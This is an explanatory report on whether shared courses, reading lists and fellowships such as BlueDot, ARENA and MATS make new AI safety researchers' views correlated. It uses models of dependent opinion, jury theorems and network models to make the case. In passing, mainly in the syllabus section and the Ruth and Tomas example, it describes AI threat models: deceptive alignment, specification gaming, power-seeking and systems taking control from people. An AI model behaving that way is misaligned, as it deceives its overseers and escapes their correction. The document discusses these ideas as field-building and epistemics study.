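# Shared courses, reading lists and fellowships as a source of correlated views among new AI safety researchers

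## How people enter AI safety research, and the question this raises

AI safety research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked on these risks full time in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025. The guide also cites an estimate from Kairos and Constellation, which run training programmes, that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026. Some of them will take two fellowships and some will leave, but newcomers still make up a large share of the field.

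Many entrants to AI safety (people in roughly their first three years of work or study in the field) follow a similar route. They take an introductory course, read a few online forums, perhaps attend a technical bootcamp, and then do research under a mentor on a fellowship. They share many readings and some teachers, which makes their later agreement hard to interpret. If most newly trained researchers name the same danger, they may have weighed the evidence separately, or they may have learned the view from the same readings and teachers.

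### The usual route

The best-known introductory course began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. It was first called AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that grew out of the groups in 2022, now runs the course. It made 342 offers for the 2022 course, and participants worked through a fixed list of readings that the AI researcher Richard Ngo had compiled. By 2026, more than 10,000 people had taken a BlueDot course, but that total includes courses on governance and biosecurity.

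Most beginners now start with a general course called AGI Strategy and then specialise. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes the specialist course for researchers and engineers, which is free and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants read and write for two or three hours, then spend two hours on a video call with about eight peers and a facilitator who works in the field. The readings also reach people who never apply to BlueDot. Its staff estimated in *Who we are* that over 100 local groups were running their own courses from its curricula.

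The forums have no set schedule or teachers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning. The EA Forum opened in 2014 for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. The Alignment Forum, a smaller sister site of LessWrong, followed in 2018. Anyone can read it, but only approved members can post directly. Forum readers vote on posts, and their votes help determine which posts others see.

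ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches technical skills. Its second run, in mid-2023, lasted six weeks. The eighth ran in London for five weeks in May and June 2026. ARENA reports that 571 people applied and 26 finished. Participants program in pairs with help from teaching assistants. They study how language models work internally, how to train systems using rewards, and how to test models for dangerous abilities. Guest speakers came from Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception.

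The mentored fellowship with the widest reach is MATS (originally Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars, now Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), which has run since late 2021. Its first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for a programme of 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, with at least an hour a week of a mentor's time. Many fellows then stay on for another 6 to 12 months. The ratio of fellows to mentors fell from more than four to one in 2022 to barely more than one to one in 2026, so any single mentor now influences the views of a smaller share of a cohort. But many of the 2026 mentors supervise projects jointly and take fellows through one shared application. By the spring of 2026, MATS counted 527 alumni and was moving to three cohorts a year.

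These stages connect, and at times one has been a condition of the next. In May 2023 MATS required its fellows to have background knowledge at the level of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, and it advertised on the course's job board, LessWrong and the EA Forum. MATS has since dropped this condition, and its *Frequently asked questions* for the winter 2027 cohort does not require earlier experience in AI safety. But MATS still tells applicants that they should already know the main models of AI risk, and it recommends ARENA and the forums as preparation. BlueDot calls itself a talent pipeline and names MATS and ARENA among the places its graduates go. ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps in Europe, looks for people who have taken a first step such as a BlueDot course.

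People who come through the route go on to run it. Asya Bergal makes grants for training programmes at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, and has collected the career histories of several researchers and organisers. Ryan Kidd took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, joined the MATS pilot, and has helped lead MATS since late 2022. Marius Hobbhahn was a MATS fellow in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research. In June 2026 he was giving talks to ARENA participants.

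In 2023, Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Only 5 named the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals and 6 named MATS, while 12 named LessWrong, 37 named Yudkowsky's writing and 82 named university groups. These results are a reason not to treat everyone in the field as a product of the same course. They are weaker evidence than they look, because many respondents had chosen their careers before the courses existed, and because students often take the course through a university group. One of Bergal's case histories describes a Harvard student who joined his university group's AI Safety Fundamentals reading group and went on to MATS. The survey also asked what had changed people's careers, not what had shaped their opinions.

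### One entrant's year

Ruth, an invented entrant, is finishing a physics degree in Manchester in autumn 2025. A friend sends her a LessWrong post about AI systems that deceive their developers. She reads a dozen more, signs up for the AGI Strategy course, and over the winter takes the technical course at five hours a week. She argues about the readings with eight strangers on a video call. By February she can explain "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them), and she has a view about which danger is most serious.

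In March she applies to ARENA, and in late May she starts in London. She builds a small language model from scratch and has lunch most days with people from the safety organisations that share the building. In her second week she applies to MATS. She is accepted, and at the end of September she begins ten weeks of research in Berkeley, about a year after that first post.

A small number of organisations chose much of what Ruth read, and the people who tested her arguments had mostly read the same things, though nobody told her what to conclude. She may not be able to tell whether her view about the most serious danger is the result of a year's hard thinking or the view that almost anyone would hold after that year.

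### Two hypotheses

The common-judgment hypothesis is that shared training makes people's conclusions alike. Ruth and her fellow graduates end up with more similar beliefs about what could go wrong, and how likely it is, than they would have if they had studied the subject separately. The common-vocabulary hypothesis is that training gives them terms, distinctions and a stock of known arguments, which they use to disagree more precisely than they could before.

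The organisers say they want the second outcome. When BlueDot Impact announced its founding, it said participants should engage "deeply and critically" with the literature. One of ARENA's early goals was to help participants inform their own views of the competing research agendas. MATS tells its fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn a mentor's picture of the problem thoroughly but not adopt it just because the mentor holds it. MATS gave that advice in reply to critics who feared that training programmes were filling the field with deferential newcomers, a concern it called real. These intentions are weak evidence about results, since a programme can encourage dissent and still give everyone the same starting point.

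"Agreement" can mean several things here, and we can tell the hypotheses apart only if we separate those meanings. Suppose Ruth compares her views with those of Tomas, another invented graduate of the same courses.

| Level of agreement | Ruth | Tomas | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Uses "deceptive alignment" for a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue another aim later | Uses the term in the same way | Yes |
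| Which questions matter | How people can supervise systems that outperform them | The same question | Yes |
| Threat model (an account of how AI could cause serious harm, from cause to outcome) | A deceptive model escapes human control | Many ordinary systems, none of them deceptive, gradually take over decisions from people | No |
| Probability of catastrophe by 2050 | 20% | 20% | In the number only |

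Ruth and Tomas would appear to agree in a survey that asked only for the probability, but to disagree sharply in one that asked about threat models. Under the common-judgment hypothesis, new researchers have similar threat models and probabilities, and similar reasons for them. Under the common-vocabulary hypothesis, the similarity is mostly limited to more general things, such as the terms they use.

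A course has to choose which questions, concepts and examples to present (its framing). That choice can lead people to agree about which questions matter, even while they argue freely about the answers. Ruth and Tomas might spend an evening disputing the odds of deceptive alignment, in what would sound to a listener like healthy dissent, without either of them asking whether the concentration of power in a few companies is the greater harm.

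The hypotheses predict different changes in students' beliefs over a course. For example, five students might begin by putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 70%. If training makes judgments alike, they might finish, in the same order, at 20%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 32%. If it supplies a vocabulary for disagreement, they might finish at 5%, 2%, 30%, 25% and 65%. The average is about 25% in all three cases, so reporting only the average would hide the difference. The gap between the highest and lowest answers starts at 68 points and falls to 12 in the first case and 63 in the second. In practice, the common-judgment hypothesis also predicts that the average will move towards the view presented in the readings, and that graduates of two courses with different readings will reach different estimates.

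The spread of answers is an imperfect test. Someone who has never thought about the subject may answer 50% to mean "no idea", so answers could narrow partly because people stop guessing. People also converge when the evidence is good, as medical students do when they learn that bacteria cause infections, and that kind of agreement isn't a problem. Agreement would be troubling if views were correlated in a stricter sense, meaning that, given the truth of the matter, they matched more often than they would if each person had judged separately.

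The reasons graduates give for their views can help show whether their judgments have simply converged or they have gained a shared language for disagreement. In the first case, they should offer the same few arguments with the same examples, and struggle to argue against them except with objections from the readings. In the second, they should use the same terms to support different conclusions, and each should be able to state an opponent's case in a form the opponent would accept. They should also be able to say what evidence would change their minds, and their answers should differ.

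### Selection and training

Graduates of a programme can think alike even if it changed no one's mind, because it may attract, admit or keep people who already agree. Similarity that arises this way is a selection effect, while similarity that arises because the programme changes what its participants think is a training effect.

Suppose that 30% of machine learning students believe that a deceptive model is the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and that three imaginary courses each take 20 students. The Oslo course attracts people who have already read about the idea; 16 believe it on the first day, and the same 16 believe it on the last. In Lisbon, 6 believe it at the start, which matches the general rate, and 16 believe it at the end. In Toronto, 12 believe it at the start and nobody changes their mind, but 5 of the 8 doubters get bored and leave, so 12 of the 15 who finish are believers.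 A researcher who surveyed only the graduates would find 80% agreement in all three cities, but the teaching produced that agreement only in Lisbon. A new reading list might therefore widen the range of views in Lisbon, while the Oslo course would need to recruit differently and the Toronto course would need to find out why its sceptics leave.

BlueDot's follow-up of its 2022 course shows the same problem with careers instead of beliefs. Of the 342 people it admitted, 18 were already working on AI safety, and by 2024 the number was 123. Of the additional 105, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to enter the field, so they might have done so without the course. The other 20 had shown no interest, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. This is uncertain, because BlueDot had no comparison group, and ChatGPT's release in late 2022 drew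 many people towards AI who had never taken a course. The course may still have made a difference to the 85, since many told BlueDot that it had helped them find a role sooner.

ARENA surveys its participants at the start and end of the programme, which is the right design for detecting a training effect. In 2026, their average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. This is a rise in career commitment, and people can become more committed to working on a problem while becoming less sure what the problem is. The starting figure was also high, as expected for a programme that selects people partly for how likely they are to pursue AI safety.

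Programmes may also select for opinions directly. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, an unsigned analysis of unconfirmed origin, looked at about 2,200 applications to MATS for summer 2026 and compared each applicant's ordering of AI risks with a reference ordering. Mentors ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants closest to the reference, and 3.8% of the fifth furthest from it. Applicants closer to the reference may have known the field better and also been better at research, so these figures do not show that anyone picked people for their opinions. Either way, the successful applicants would have leaned towards the reference ordering before the fellowship began.

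When people enter the field in several stages, the two effects reinforce each other. If an introductory course persuades Ruth of a threat model and MATS then prefers applicants who hold it, a study of MATS alone would find a selection effect, while one that followed her from the first LessWrong post would find that the course had changed her mind. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to question the same people before and after each stage, track those who drop out, and ask the same questions of similar applicants who never got a place.

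## What agreement is worth among people taught from the same sources

Suppose 100 graduates of one introductory course each put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at about 20%. Their agreement is evidence that the figure is roughly right, but how strong that evidence is depends on how they reached the figure. If each of them worked alone from different material, it would be a strange coincidence for all 100 to make the same mistake. If they all took the figure from a single essay, their 100 answers are no stronger evidence than the essay itself. Real graduates fall somewhere between these cases.

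### Conditional independence and the effective number

People who know a subject well often agree because they are often right, so agreement alone is not a sign of copying. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), a philosophy paper on how to combine other people's opinions, imagines two students, Beth and Chad, who each get five-sixths of the yes-or-no questions in a logic exam right. Even if they never speak, they will give the same answer to at least two-thirds of the questions. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 26 questions in 36, with both right on 25 and both wrong on one.

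How much two people's agreement is worth depends on whether they agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain. Their judgments of a claim are conditionally independent if, once you know whether the claim is true, knowing one judgment doesn't help you predict the other. Suppose that a claim is false and that Ruth, the invented entrant, has accepted it. If her mistake makes it more likely that her fellow graduate Tomas has accepted it too, their judgments are dependent. If her judgment makes no difference to his chance of accepting the claim, and the same holds for true claims, their judgments are conditionally independent.

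Someone who knows nothing about a question and sees only Beth's answer should be about 83% confident in it. If Chad independently gives the same answer, either both are right (25 chances in 36) or both are wrong (1 in 36), so their confidence should rise to 25/26, or about 96%. If Chad copied Beth, their confidence should stay at 83%.

A similar calculation works for numerical estimates. Treat each graduate's estimate as the truth plus an error, and let σ² be the variance of the errors, a measure of their typical size. When *n* graduates make unrelated errors, the errors partly cancel out, and the variance of the average estimate is σ²/*n*. When the errors of any two graduates have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. We can then ask how many independent judges would produce an equally reliable average. This is the effective number:

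effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 10 graduates | 100 graduates | 1,000 graduates | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between graduates' views is 0.1, which would be hard to notice in conversation, 100 graduates are worth about 9 independent judges. At 0.3, they are worth about 3. Adding more graduates cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

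The ceiling exists because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose a typical graduate's estimate is off by 10 percentage points, and 30% of the variance comes from something all the graduates share, such as an outdated figure in a reading. Across 100 graduates the individual errors nearly cancel, but the shared error remains, so the average is still typically off by about 5.5 points. The average of 100 independent judges would be off by about 1 point. With ρ at 0.3, expanding the course from 100 graduates to 1,000 adds the equivalent of less than a tenth of an independent judge. Adding one equally reliable outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds a full independent judge, provided we weight her answer for its independence instead of counting it the same as each graduate's.

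It is hard to estimate ρ for AI safety. The formula uses the correlation between people's errors, not their answers, and nobody can calculate the errors in forecasts of an AI catastrophe until the outcome is clear. Researchers could measure the correlation on short-term questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, but a group might share few errors about benchmarks and many about catastrophe. The formula also assumes that every pair of graduates is equally correlated, but two fellows with the same mentor probably share more errors than two people who took the same course in different years.

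Shared training can still be worthwhile despite the loss of independence, because it may make each person a better judge. Suppose that untrained people are typically off by 20 points but make unrelated errors, while graduates are off by 10 points with a correlation of 0.3. The average estimate of five graduates is then typically off by 6.6 points, compared with 8.9 for five untrained people. The two groups are equally accurate at 11 members, and untrained people do better in larger groups. But untrained people have seen the same films and read the same news, and if their errors have a correlation of even 0.1, the graduates do better at every group size. So a critic of shared courses has to show that groups lose more accuracy from correlated errors than they gain from better individual judgment, compared with whatever their members would otherwise have learned.

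### Whether followers add evidence

Philosophers have debated the more basic question of whether someone who takes a view from another person adds any evidence for it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count the other experts on each side. He described a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Intuitively, a guru with a thousand such followers is no more credible than a guru with ten.

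Goldman supported the intuition with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of some evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 4 multiplies the odds of the claim by 4, and evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change them. If the guru accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, his acceptance has a ratio of 4. A blind follower is certain to agree with him whether the claim is true or false, so the follower's agreement has a ratio of 1. The combined ratio therefore stays at 4 however many followers agree.

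Even a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, adds no evidence if she is just as likely to accept his mistakes as his correct views. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Similarly, if a student rejects a fifth of what her course teaches, but rejects true and false claims at the same rate, her acceptance of the rest adds no evidence beyond the course itself, even though she may look like an independent thinker.

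Goldman argued that a second opinion can add evidence if the person who holds it had some chance of avoiding the first person's mistake. She might have reached her view entirely independently, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who runs her own experiment. Or she might have listened to the first person's reasons, thought of objections he had missed, and found that the objections failed. New AI safety researchers can seldom get independent evidence of the first kind on the largest questions, because nobody has observed the outcome. Most of the evidence a course graduate can add therefore has to come from scrutinizing other people's reasons, which the discussion sessions in these courses are supposed to encourage.

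The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should treat experts as independent unless we have a reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have often been influenced by the same third expert even if they have never influenced each other. His objection is stronger for people who have taken the same course, since the reading list shows who the third experts were. Goldman also treated credentials as a form of agreement, because established experts certify trainees who have mastered the methods and know the claims that those experts consider fundamental. If a mentor vouches for a fellow's judgment partly because the fellow sees the problem as the mentor does, the endorsement is not a separate check on that view.

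David Coady agreed in *When experts disagree* (2006) that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he denied that dependent opinions are always worthless and argued that Goldman's formal proof relied on an illegitimate assumption. According to a review of his later book, *What to Believe Now*, he thought that the strength of experts' evaluations of one another could make up for their lack of independence. Because people choose whom to follow, the trust of 50 mathematicians in the same colleague's proofs is evidence that she is good at proofs, even if none of them has checked the latest one.

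By Coady's reasoning, the deference of experienced researchers deserves some weight because they have had years to find out whose predictions hold up, but a newcomer's deserves much less. When Ruth signed up for her first course, she couldn't have told a good reading list from a bad one, and she chose the course because it was free and well known. Her trust in its authors was evidence of their reputation, which we could have observed without her.

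Coady also drew on research into information cascades, which *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys. In the simplest kind of cascade, people take turns choosing between two options, such as two research problems. Each has a private hunch that is right 70% of the time and can see what the earlier people chose. If the first two choose the same problem, the third should join them even when her own hunch favours the other, because it is one hunch against two. Everyone after her should do the same. A hundred people can rationally end up working on one problem because of two hunches. They will be right about 84% of the time, so an outsider would do better to follow them than to follow one person's hunch, but she would be wrong to count their choices as 100 independent judgments.

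In a 2010 essay on disagreement that Barnett quotes, Thomas Kelly agreed with Goldman that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Kelly discussed an observation by G. A. Cohen, a philosopher trained at Oxford. Nearly all the Oxford-trained philosophers of Cohen's generation believed that statements true by meaning alone differ importantly from statements true because of how the world is. Most of those who had studied at Harvard, where the leading philosopher rejected this distinction, rejected it too. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. He thought the students at each university had heard good arguments, and that personal contact with their teachers had made those arguments more persuasive.

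A student who simply adopts a wise teacher's opinions may be right more often than one who works everything out for herself. But Kelly argued that the first student's opinion adds nothing to the teacher's, so Cohen should sharply discount the number of people on both sides. The same discount applies to disagreement within AI safety. If 60 fellows split evenly between the views of two mentors, the split may be little more than a disagreement between two people, even if it looks as if a large group of researchers has examined the question and found it finely balanced.

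Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that "dependent" covers very different kinds of people. Barnett explains her argument with the students from his logic exam. If Chad checks Beth's answer before he copies it, his agreement adds support, because a checked answer is more likely to be right. If he doesn't check the answer but has satisfied himself that Beth is good at logic, his agreement still adds some support. Lackey called both cases autonomous dependence, in which a person relies on someone else critically and stays alert to signs of error. Lackey agreed that if Chad merely parrots Beth, he adds nothing. But she thought his irrational way of forming beliefs explained this, without any general rule against dependent opinions.

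Barnett answered with a case in which nobody is irrational. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by how they strut, and one woman, Dawn, judges it by how they move their heads. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, it is equally likely to be either. The millions may never have met, but once we know what one of them thinks, we know what they all think. On Barnett's account, another opinion is evidence only to the extent that we could not have predicted it from the opinions we already had.

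The account also lets us calculate how much agreement from Lackey's careful copier is worth. Suppose that Chad checks Beth's answers, finds half of her mistakes, and never spoils a correct answer. When the two agree, the answer is right about 91% of the time, compared with 83% for Beth alone and 96% for two independent students who agree. If Chad appears to check carefully but never changes an answer, the figure stays at 83%. So the disagreement between Lackey and Barnett has little practical effect on how we should treat course graduates. Both allow that scrutiny can add evidence, but on Barnett's account we have to ask how often the scrutiny would have caught an error.

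Barnett adds that we should apply this test to each of a person's opinions separately. Ruth may have spent a month studying whether a particular method can detect deception in a language model, but picked up her 20% estimate in conversation. In that case, only her opinion about the method would be new evidence.

### A worked example of scrutiny

When one person convinces another with an argument, Barnett suggests asking how likely the second person was to be convinced if the argument was good, and how likely if it was bad. Suppose 20 graduates of a course examine a claim they were taught there, for instance that current training methods will produce deceptive models. Each accepts the claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false. For now, assume their decisions are independent given whether the claim is true.

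Each acceptance multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Each rejection multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. If 18 graduates accept and 2 reject, the likelihood ratio is 1.5¹⁸ × 0.25², or about 92. Someone who had given the claim a 50% chance should now be about 99% confident in it, even though each graduate would accept a false claim 60% of the time.

If 15 accept and 5 reject, the ratio is 1.5¹⁵ × 0.25⁵, or about 0.43. Although three-quarters of the graduates agree with the course, their verdict would reduce 50% confidence in the claim to about 30%. These graduates accept most of what the course tells them, so it takes more than three acceptances to outweigh one rejection.

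The results are very sensitive to how readily the graduates accept false claims. The table keeps their chance of accepting a true claim at 0.9.

| Chance of accepting a false claim | All 20 accept | 18 accept | 15 accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3,325 | 92 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 10.5 | 2.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the graduates accept claims regardless of truth, as Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors do, so even their unanimous agreement is no evidence that a claim is true. They still reject a tenth of what they hear, so a visitor to their discussions would hear some dissent. In the middle row, the graduates are only slightly able to tell true claims from false ones, and agreement among 18 of them barely doubles the odds that a claim is true. A visitor would struggle to distinguish these groups without seeing how they respond to claims known to be false. A course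 could test this by giving some participants a reading with a serious but subtle error in its argument and counting how many object.

The two hypotheses about training also have different implications here. If a course mainly supplies vocabulary and counterarguments, graduates should be less likely to accept a false claim, which makes their agreement more informative. If it mainly teaches conclusions, it moves them towards the bottom row.

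All these calculations require a count of everyone who considered the claim. Suppose that 15 graduates accept it and 5 reject it, and that 3 of the 5 then lose interest in the field. A survey of those who remain finds that 15 of 17 accept the claim, so the ratio appears to be about 27 in its favour. If all 5 leave, it appears to be 438. The true ratio, based on all 20 graduates, is 0.43, and the surveys overstate it even though nobody lied or changed their mind. Doubters can also be missing from the count because they never enrolled. *Is my view contrarian?*, a forum post about when to trust expert opinion, warns that people who doubt AGI is feasible soon probably won't focus their careers on it.

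### Shared blind spots

The assumption that graduates decide independently given the truth is the weakest part of the example. Suppose none of the readings mention a decisive objection to the claim. Each graduate may think hard, find nothing wrong, and accept the claim. They are all likely to make the same mistake, even though they have not copied one another and may never have met.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Independent Opinions?* (2013) studies this problem for jury theorems, mathematical results about how often majorities are right. The original theorem, by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers. If each member is right with the same probability, above one-half, and the votes are independent given the truth, then larger groups do better, and very large groups are almost never wrong. When each member is right 60%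 of the time, a majority of 11 people is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that both of Condorcet's conclusions are controversial, and that theorists have proved rival theorems in which even enormous groups remain fallible.

Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that opinions can be dependent even if people form them in isolation, because the same evidence may have reached all of them. Jurors who have never spoken will tend to convict the same innocent man if someone has planted his fingerprints. So we have to ask what evidence people shared, as well as whether they influenced one another.

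Suppose that on 80% of questions the course readings are a good guide, and each graduate is right with probability 0.7. On the other 20% the readings mislead, and each graduate is right with probability 0.4. Overall, a graduate is right 64% of the time. If their answers were independent, the majority view among 101 graduates would be right more than 99% of the time. But most graduates are wrong on the misleading questions, so the majority is right only about 80% of the time. Adding more graduates doesn't help, because the majority is already right on almost every question where the readings are a good guide and wrong on almost every question where they mislead.

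A blind spot in the readings similarly weakens the evidence from the 20 graduates. Suppose that if the claim is false, there is a 20% chance that the readings have left out the decisive objection, and that without it the graduates accept the claim as readily as if it were true. The ratio for 18 acceptances then falls from 92 to about 4.8. Even if 20,000 graduates all accept the claim, the ratio can't rise above 5 (1 divided by 0.2). After the first couple of dozen graduates, the best way to learn more is to ask someone who has read different things, or to search for the missing objection.

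Barnett describes a milder version in the classroom. A teacher explains some topics clearly and others confusingly, so her students tend to get the same exam questions right and the same ones wrong, though none of them copies. He also describes the opposite case, in which Beth and Chad are each strong where the other is weak. They will seldom make the same mistake, so their agreement is worth even more than that of two independent students of equal ability. By that reasoning, agreement in a discussion group with a machine learning engineer, a historian of arms control and an economist might be better evidence than agreement among people with similar training, as long as each of them knew enough to judge the claim.

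Votes can't reveal a danger that a course's framing left out of the question. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems* that a jury theorem is about a choice between two alternatives, one of which is objectively correct. The theorem doesn't cover how those alternatives were chosen. The effective-number formula has the same limit, because it applies to the answers to a question that someone has already chosen.

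### Whether too much sharing can end exploration early

A group's beliefs can be evidence for someone outside it, but they also affect what its members study next. If everyone gives up on an idea at once, nobody will produce the evidence that might have supported it.

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, explored this with a computer model in 2007 and 2010. His simulated scientists choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that might be better or worse. In each round, they use the method they think is better, then update their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. A scientist who uses the old method learns nothing about the new one, so research on the new method stops if everyone comes to think it is worse. Zollman found that communities in which everyone saw everyone else's results settled on an answer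 faster than communities in which each scientist saw the results of only a few others, but they settled on the worse method more often.

For example, three researchers might be testing a new way to detect deception in AI models. The old way works 50% of the time. The new one works 60% of the time, but the researchers know only that its success rate is either 60% or 40%. They put the probability that it is 60% at 55%, 60% and 65% respectively. Each runs 10 trials. If they pool their results, all three will abandon the new method whenever it succeeds in 14 or fewer of the 30 trials, which happens by bad luck about one time in ten. If each sees only her own results, all three will abandon it only if each gets 4 or fewer successes, which happens about one time in 200.

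The drawback of keeping the three apart is a 42% chance that at least one will have a bad run and drop a method that works, with no way to learn that her colleagues had better luck. Zollman also found that strong initial opinions can keep exploration going without limits on communication, because scientists who hold them will persist through a few bad results even if they can see everyone else's. On this account, a field might benefit from some stubborn mentors, at least while the evidence is thin. But if its members are both stubborn and isolated, they may take far too long to agree on anything.

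Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, reran models of this kind with different settings and found that limited communication helped only in a narrow range of cases, where the two methods were almost equally good, each round contained few trials and the community was small. *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020), a blog post on the debate, calls these "hard" problems because it is difficult to tell which option is better. If each of the three researchers in the example runs 100 trials instead of 10, the chance that bad luck will make them all abandon the new method is well below one in a thousand, even if they share all their results. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that reducing contact between scientists is "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities.

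Some questions in AI safety are probably hard in this sense, because researchers can't run many trials of how a method will perform on systems more capable than any that exist, and the early results may be misleading. But the effect weakens as a community grows, and the field now has over a thousand full-time workers. Zollman's scientists also share experimental results, while an introductory course shares arguments and a choice of questions, so evidence about his model doesn't transfer directly to reading lists. The model gives programmes little reason to keep entrants from seeing one another's experiments, but somewhat more reason to keep people working on several approaches until someone has tested each properly, even if most of the field already has a favourite.

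## What the introductory courses and reading lists teach

People who learn from the same reading list can share its gaps. Organisers publish many of these lists, so anyone can check which dangers a newcomer reads about first, whose arguments she reads and which objections she has to consider. The lists show what organisers asked people to read, but not what participants came to believe, since some skim the readings or finish them unpersuaded.

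### The 2022 syllabus, week by week

Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* consisted of eight weeks of reading and discussion, followed by a project. A revised course replaced the late-2022 version in February 2023. Participants prepared for about two hours a week, then met with a facilitator in groups of four to six for an hour and a half.

After an optional week on machine learning, participants read about why AGI might arrive and why its builders might not understand it. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that methods that exploit more computing power win in the long run. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, argues that larger models develop new behaviours that are hard to predict. The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky summarises a report concluding that people could probably afford the computing power for transformative AI within four decades. Ngo calls this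 estimate highly uncertain, and asks groups to consider what evidence would change their expectations rather than dwell on dates.

Week 2 introduces much of the field's vocabulary. Reward misspecification, or outer misalignment, occurs when designers reward the wrong thing. *Specification gaming*, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, collects cases in which AI systems followed their instructions literally but not as intended. Goal misgeneralisation, or inner misalignment, can occur even when the reward is right. For example, an agent that always finds its prize at the right-hand end of a level may learn to run right rather than look for the prize. In a chapter of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any goal would give an AGI reasons to seek power, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Together, the readings suggest that an AGI could easily end up with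 the wrong goal, and that most wrong goals would be dangerous.

In week 3, participants read about how misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon describe an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes two other routes in *What failure looks like*. In one, society hands more and more decisions to systems that pursue easily measured targets, and people gradually lose their influence over the future. In the other, systems that seek influence behave well until they can take control. Steinhardt adds that a model might deceive people during training.

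The next three weeks cover possible remedies. Participants study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the kinds of answers people rate highly. They then read about ways to supervise tasks that are too hard for one person to check, such as splitting a task into parts or having two AI systems debate. Week 6 is about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Week 7 combines careers, AI governance and agent foundations, which is mathematical work on what it means for a system to pursue goals.

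Weeks 1 to 7 contain 35 core readings, counting each week's extract separately and a choice among three blog posts as one. Ngo lists Christiano as an author of six, himself of four, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah of three and Steinhardt of two, so 15 of the 35 readings are listed under one of these four names. Their full share is larger, because Ngo shortens long author lists and Christiano co-wrote some readings listed under other first authors, including *AI safety via debate*. Participants read at least two pieces by Christiano in each of weeks 3, 4 and 5, so many would have learned both the problem and the proposed solutions partly in his terms.

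### What BlueDot changed

The course soon began to split. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, one participant's notes, lists governance as the default topic for week 7 and agent foundations as the alternative. BlueDot now divides the material between two courses, AGI Strategy and Technical AI Safety. The technical course has six units, which cover the problem, training methods, evaluations, interpretability, limiting harm, and next steps.

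Few of the 2022 core readings remain core readings in later courses. Ngo's first three weeks use 13 distinct works as core readings. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, from an undated version of the later Alignment course, lists one of these as core and five as optional. The 2026 technical course covers similar ground in a lesson called "Building AI safely is hard", which has none of the 13 as core readings and one as optional, according to BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*.

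| Reading | Ngo's syllabus, late 2022 | Alignment course, Unit 2, undated | Technical AI Safety, "Building AI safely is hard", 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Four background claims* | Core | Core | Absent |
| *Superintelligence*, on instrumental convergence | Core | Optional | Absent |
| *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity* | Core | Optional | Absent |
| *What failure looks like* | Core | Optional | Optional |
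| *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | Optional | Core | Core |
| *What is AI alignment?* | Absent | Core | Core |

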